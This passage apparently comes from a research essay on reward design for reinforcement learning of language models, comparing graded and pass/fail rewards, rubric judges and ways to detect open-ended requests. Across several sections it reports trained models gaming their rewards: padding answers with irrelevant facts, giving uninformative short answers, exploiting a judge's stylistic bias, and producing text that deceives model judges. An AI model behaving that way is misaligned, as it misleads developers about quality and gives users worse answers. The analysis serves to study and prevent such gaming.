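At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured what share of them all three frontier models judged unmet. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The judge made three kinds of error about equally often: it accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the response merely implied, or accepted the right topic in place of the right claim. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should prevent some errors of the first kind.

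Some problems remained even with a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. In medicine, the frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults.

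With a pass mark, a model would gain nothing by adding more once a response was complete enough to pass. That should limit padding, but the experiment didn't test this because it used a weighted sum. A response full of false statements would still pass if the rubric had no criterion against them.

### Direct comparisons of graded and pass/fail rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward while training an eight-billion-parameter model to make fewer factual errors. The graded reward was the share of a response's claims that web documents supported. The pass/fail reward was 1 if a checker found no contradiction between the response and the documents, and 0 otherwise.

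| Training | Incorrect claims in long answers | AlpacaEval (general chat quality) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Graded reward | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Pass/fail reward | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The model trained on the graded reward learned to add true but irrelevant facts and to make safe, general statements. The model trained on the pass/fail reward averaged 13.6 claims per biography instead of 30.0, but almost as many were correct, 8.6 instead of 8.8.

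The two rewards differed both in scale and in what they checked, since one checked separate claims and the other checked the whole response. Two further tests help separate these effects. When Chen and colleagues turned the graded score into pass/fail with a cutoff of 0.5, training still harmed general quality. When they kept the whole-response checker but had it rate responses from 0 to 10, the model exploited the checker's bias toward certain styles. Both the pass/fail form and a suitable check seem to have mattered.

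Their pass mark also let through very short, uninformative answers, because these contained almost nothing that could be wrong. The model gave such answers in one set of runs with a KL penalty of β = 0.001, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. A rubric could also require a minimum amount of content.

*Echo-N1* (2025), a paper on training for empathetic conversation, reports that discrete rewards worked better than continuous ones and delayed gaming. The delay is useful if the developer stops training before gaming starts, but discrete rewards can still be gamed.

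Gaming persists partly because an inconsistent judge turns a pass mark into a graded reward. Suppose the judge passes an honest, good toast 60% of the time and a formulaic one every time, so their average rewards are 0.6 and 1. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the formulaic toast's probability relative to the honest one's by e⁴, or about 55. Lowering the pass mark helps if honest toasts then pass almost every time, but bad toasts will also pass more often.

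A pass mark cannot exclude a response that fools the judge completely. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model with a judge that reasons before it scores. On a creative writing benchmark, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models. It had learned to produce text that deceived model judges, including GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. Such text scores near the top, so raising the cutoff removes honest responses before deceptive ones.

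### Learning from pass/fail rewards

Pass/fail rewards can also slow learning. In GRPO, a group of responses that all pass or all fail gives the model nothing to learn from. If one response in 100 passes on a given prompt, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, therefore recommends partial credit unless the task really is pass/fail and the model already succeeds sometimes.

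Partial credit may help mainly at the start. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared rewarding a program for the share of tests it passes with rewarding it only for passing them all. In the main experiment, partial credit sped up early learning and ended slightly ahead on pass@1 but behind on pass@k at larger k. A developer could begin with partial credit and switch to a pass mark once responses pass regularly.

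### The case for the best answer

Someone who asks for a eulogy will probably deliver only one, and would rather have a moving one than an adequate one. A pass mark gives both the same reward, so if all of a model's responses pass, the reward provides no signal for improvement. If the mark is low, the filtered reference distribution mostly produces what the model was already likely to write. Philosophers' objection to satisficing is also strongest here, because a better response is available and the user would want it.

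Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that training depends most on telling excellent responses from great ones. Their theory measures quality by rank among the reference model's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If the reward is accurate and β = 0.1, the exponential in the KL-penalized target gives the best response 148 times the weight of the median one. Reward errors among the top responses therefore do much more harm than errors lower down, and a reward that orders only the top responses correctly can be nearly as good as a perfect one.

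The same theory gives the loss in average rank from using a pass mark instead of a graded reward. If the mark accepts the top fraction c of responses, a draw from the filtered reference distribution has an average rank of 1 − c/2. This is also the probability that it beats a random response from the reference model. The table compares the pass mark with a perfectly accurate graded reward, with β set so that both distributions have the same KL divergence from the reference model.

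| Share of responses accepted | Win rate with a pass mark | Win rate with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 63% |
| 50% | 75% | 82% |
| 10% | 95% | 96% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

Accepting any answer above a threshold loses very little quality if the threshold is high, but much more if it is low. Perfect ranking is also unrealistic. If the reward orders the top 10% of answers at random, ranking them gains nothing over treating them as equal. If it orders them backwards, a maximizer picks the worst answer in that group, which has a win rate of 90%.

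A win rate counts a slight preference the same as a strong one. If one speech in a thousand would move the audience to tears and the rest would only please them, raising the win rate from 99.9% to 100% could matter more than all the gains before that.

*Chasing the Tail* reports gains from finer distinctions. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, compared pairs of strong responses and added criteria that separated them. The researchers then trained a small model with either the original or the refined rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of Qwen3-8B. The refined rubrics raised the win rate from 31.3% to 39.7% on general prompts and from 21.7% to 34.4% on medical ones, and raised the HealthBench score from 0.30 to 0.35. Refining the rubrics with weaker responses helped less.

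GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the win rates partly measure how well the model learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The gain on HealthBench is more convincing because physicians wrote its criteria. According to the theory, ranking matters most among strong responses, but even after refinement the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half of those pairs, counting ties as errors, compared with about 70% of pairs of weaker responses.

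Some of the improvement also had little to do with excellence. In one medical example, the added criterion required a response to say that the patient needed urgent imaging. A doctor might well call an answer unacceptable if it left this out, in which case the new criterion corrected the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

None of this measures how much readers value differences between acceptable responses. Reward scores may track opinion poorly when responses are close in quality, but readers can still care which one they get. The cutoff on harmlessness scores in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* doesn't show how much they value differences in humour or beauty. A developer could find out by showing readers two accepted responses and asking what they would give up, such as a minute's wait, to get the one they prefer.

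### Answering the objection

If accepted responses are mediocre, the developer can raise the threshold. A higher threshold keeps the variety among responses that still pass and, as the table shows, can lose little compared with perfect ranking. It requires a better judge, because wrongly accepted responses make up a larger share of what passes when acceptable ones are rare. The developer also needs many more drafts, and the limit on unexpected harms gets weaker.

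Another reply is to rank responses only where the differences are reliable. Viswanathan and colleagues' reward clustering does roughly this by giving near-equal scores the same reward, although they acknowledge that it may slow learning and so limit a model's peak ability. Xie and colleagues also convert comparison scores for open-ended reports into a few ordered levels during reinforcement learning. A developer could sample broadly from the highest level that contains several meaning classes. A toast would then displace another only if it were reliably better, not if it merely scored 0.01 higher.

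The request can also set the standard. Someone who asks for ten ideas wants breadth, while someone who asks for the single best line wants the highest-scoring answer. For the toasts, always returning y2 gives a score of 0.82, while the filtered reference distribution averages about 0.80. If many people are asking, getting three kinds of toast is worth that small drop in score. It would not be worth the larger drop for one person if y2 had a trustworthy score of 0.95. For that person, the system could draw many drafts, discard those that are clearly weaker and show the rest.

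I find the objection convincing when the pass mark is low or when the request is for one exceptional piece of work. It is much weaker when the ranking of answers above the pass mark is mostly noise.

### Recognizing requests with many answers

A system that adapts its standard to the request has to identify which requests have many acceptable answers. It could sample several drafts and count the distinct meanings, but drafts can also vary because the model does not know the answer. If a model gives five different names for "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", all five may be right, but if it gives five different names for the winner of the men's singles, at least four are wrong. Low variety is also an unreliable sign, because a collapsed model may compare time to a river in nearly every draft even though many other metaphors would be acceptable.

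A better test is whether two different drafts could both be right. Novak Djokovic and Juan Sebastián Cabal could both have been winners at Wimbledon in 2019, but they couldn't both have won the men's singles. To apply this test, the model has to interpret the question correctly, but it doesn't have to be able to answer it.

There is little direct evidence that models can do this. Viswanathan and colleagues came fairly close to testing it when they ran reward models on the Ties portion of RewardBench 2. On one of its measures, a model passes a prompt if the gap between the lowest-scored correct answer and the highest-scored incorrect one is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Skywork V1 passed on 52% of prompts, Skywork V2 on 46%, GRM on 44% and ArmoRM on 21%. These models often scored correct answers at least as far apart from each other as from wrong ones. But they only scored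 answers they were given, so a model could fail this test and still recognize an open-ended request from its wording.

People can apply such distinctions fairly consistently, as the raters in Jain and colleagues' study did when they judged which differences between responses mattered. A developer could have a model sort requests into the same eight types and check a sample of its labels against human ones.

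Treating an open request as if it had one answer gives everyone the same reply. Treating a factual question as open is harmless if the boundary is accurate, because only the wording varies. But if the boundary accepts one wrong name along with the right one, giving each meaning class equal probability makes half the replies wrong. Filtering the reference distribution instead keeps the wrong name's share in line with how often the reference model gives it, so the filtered distribution is a safer default when the type of request is uncertain.

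Many requests combine parts that have one correct answer with parts that have many acceptable ones. A toast for a named colleague who is retiring after 30 years has one correct name and one correct number, but the tone, joke and closing wish are open. Treating the whole request as one type would get part of it wrong. A rubric can require the correct name and number and leave the rest open.
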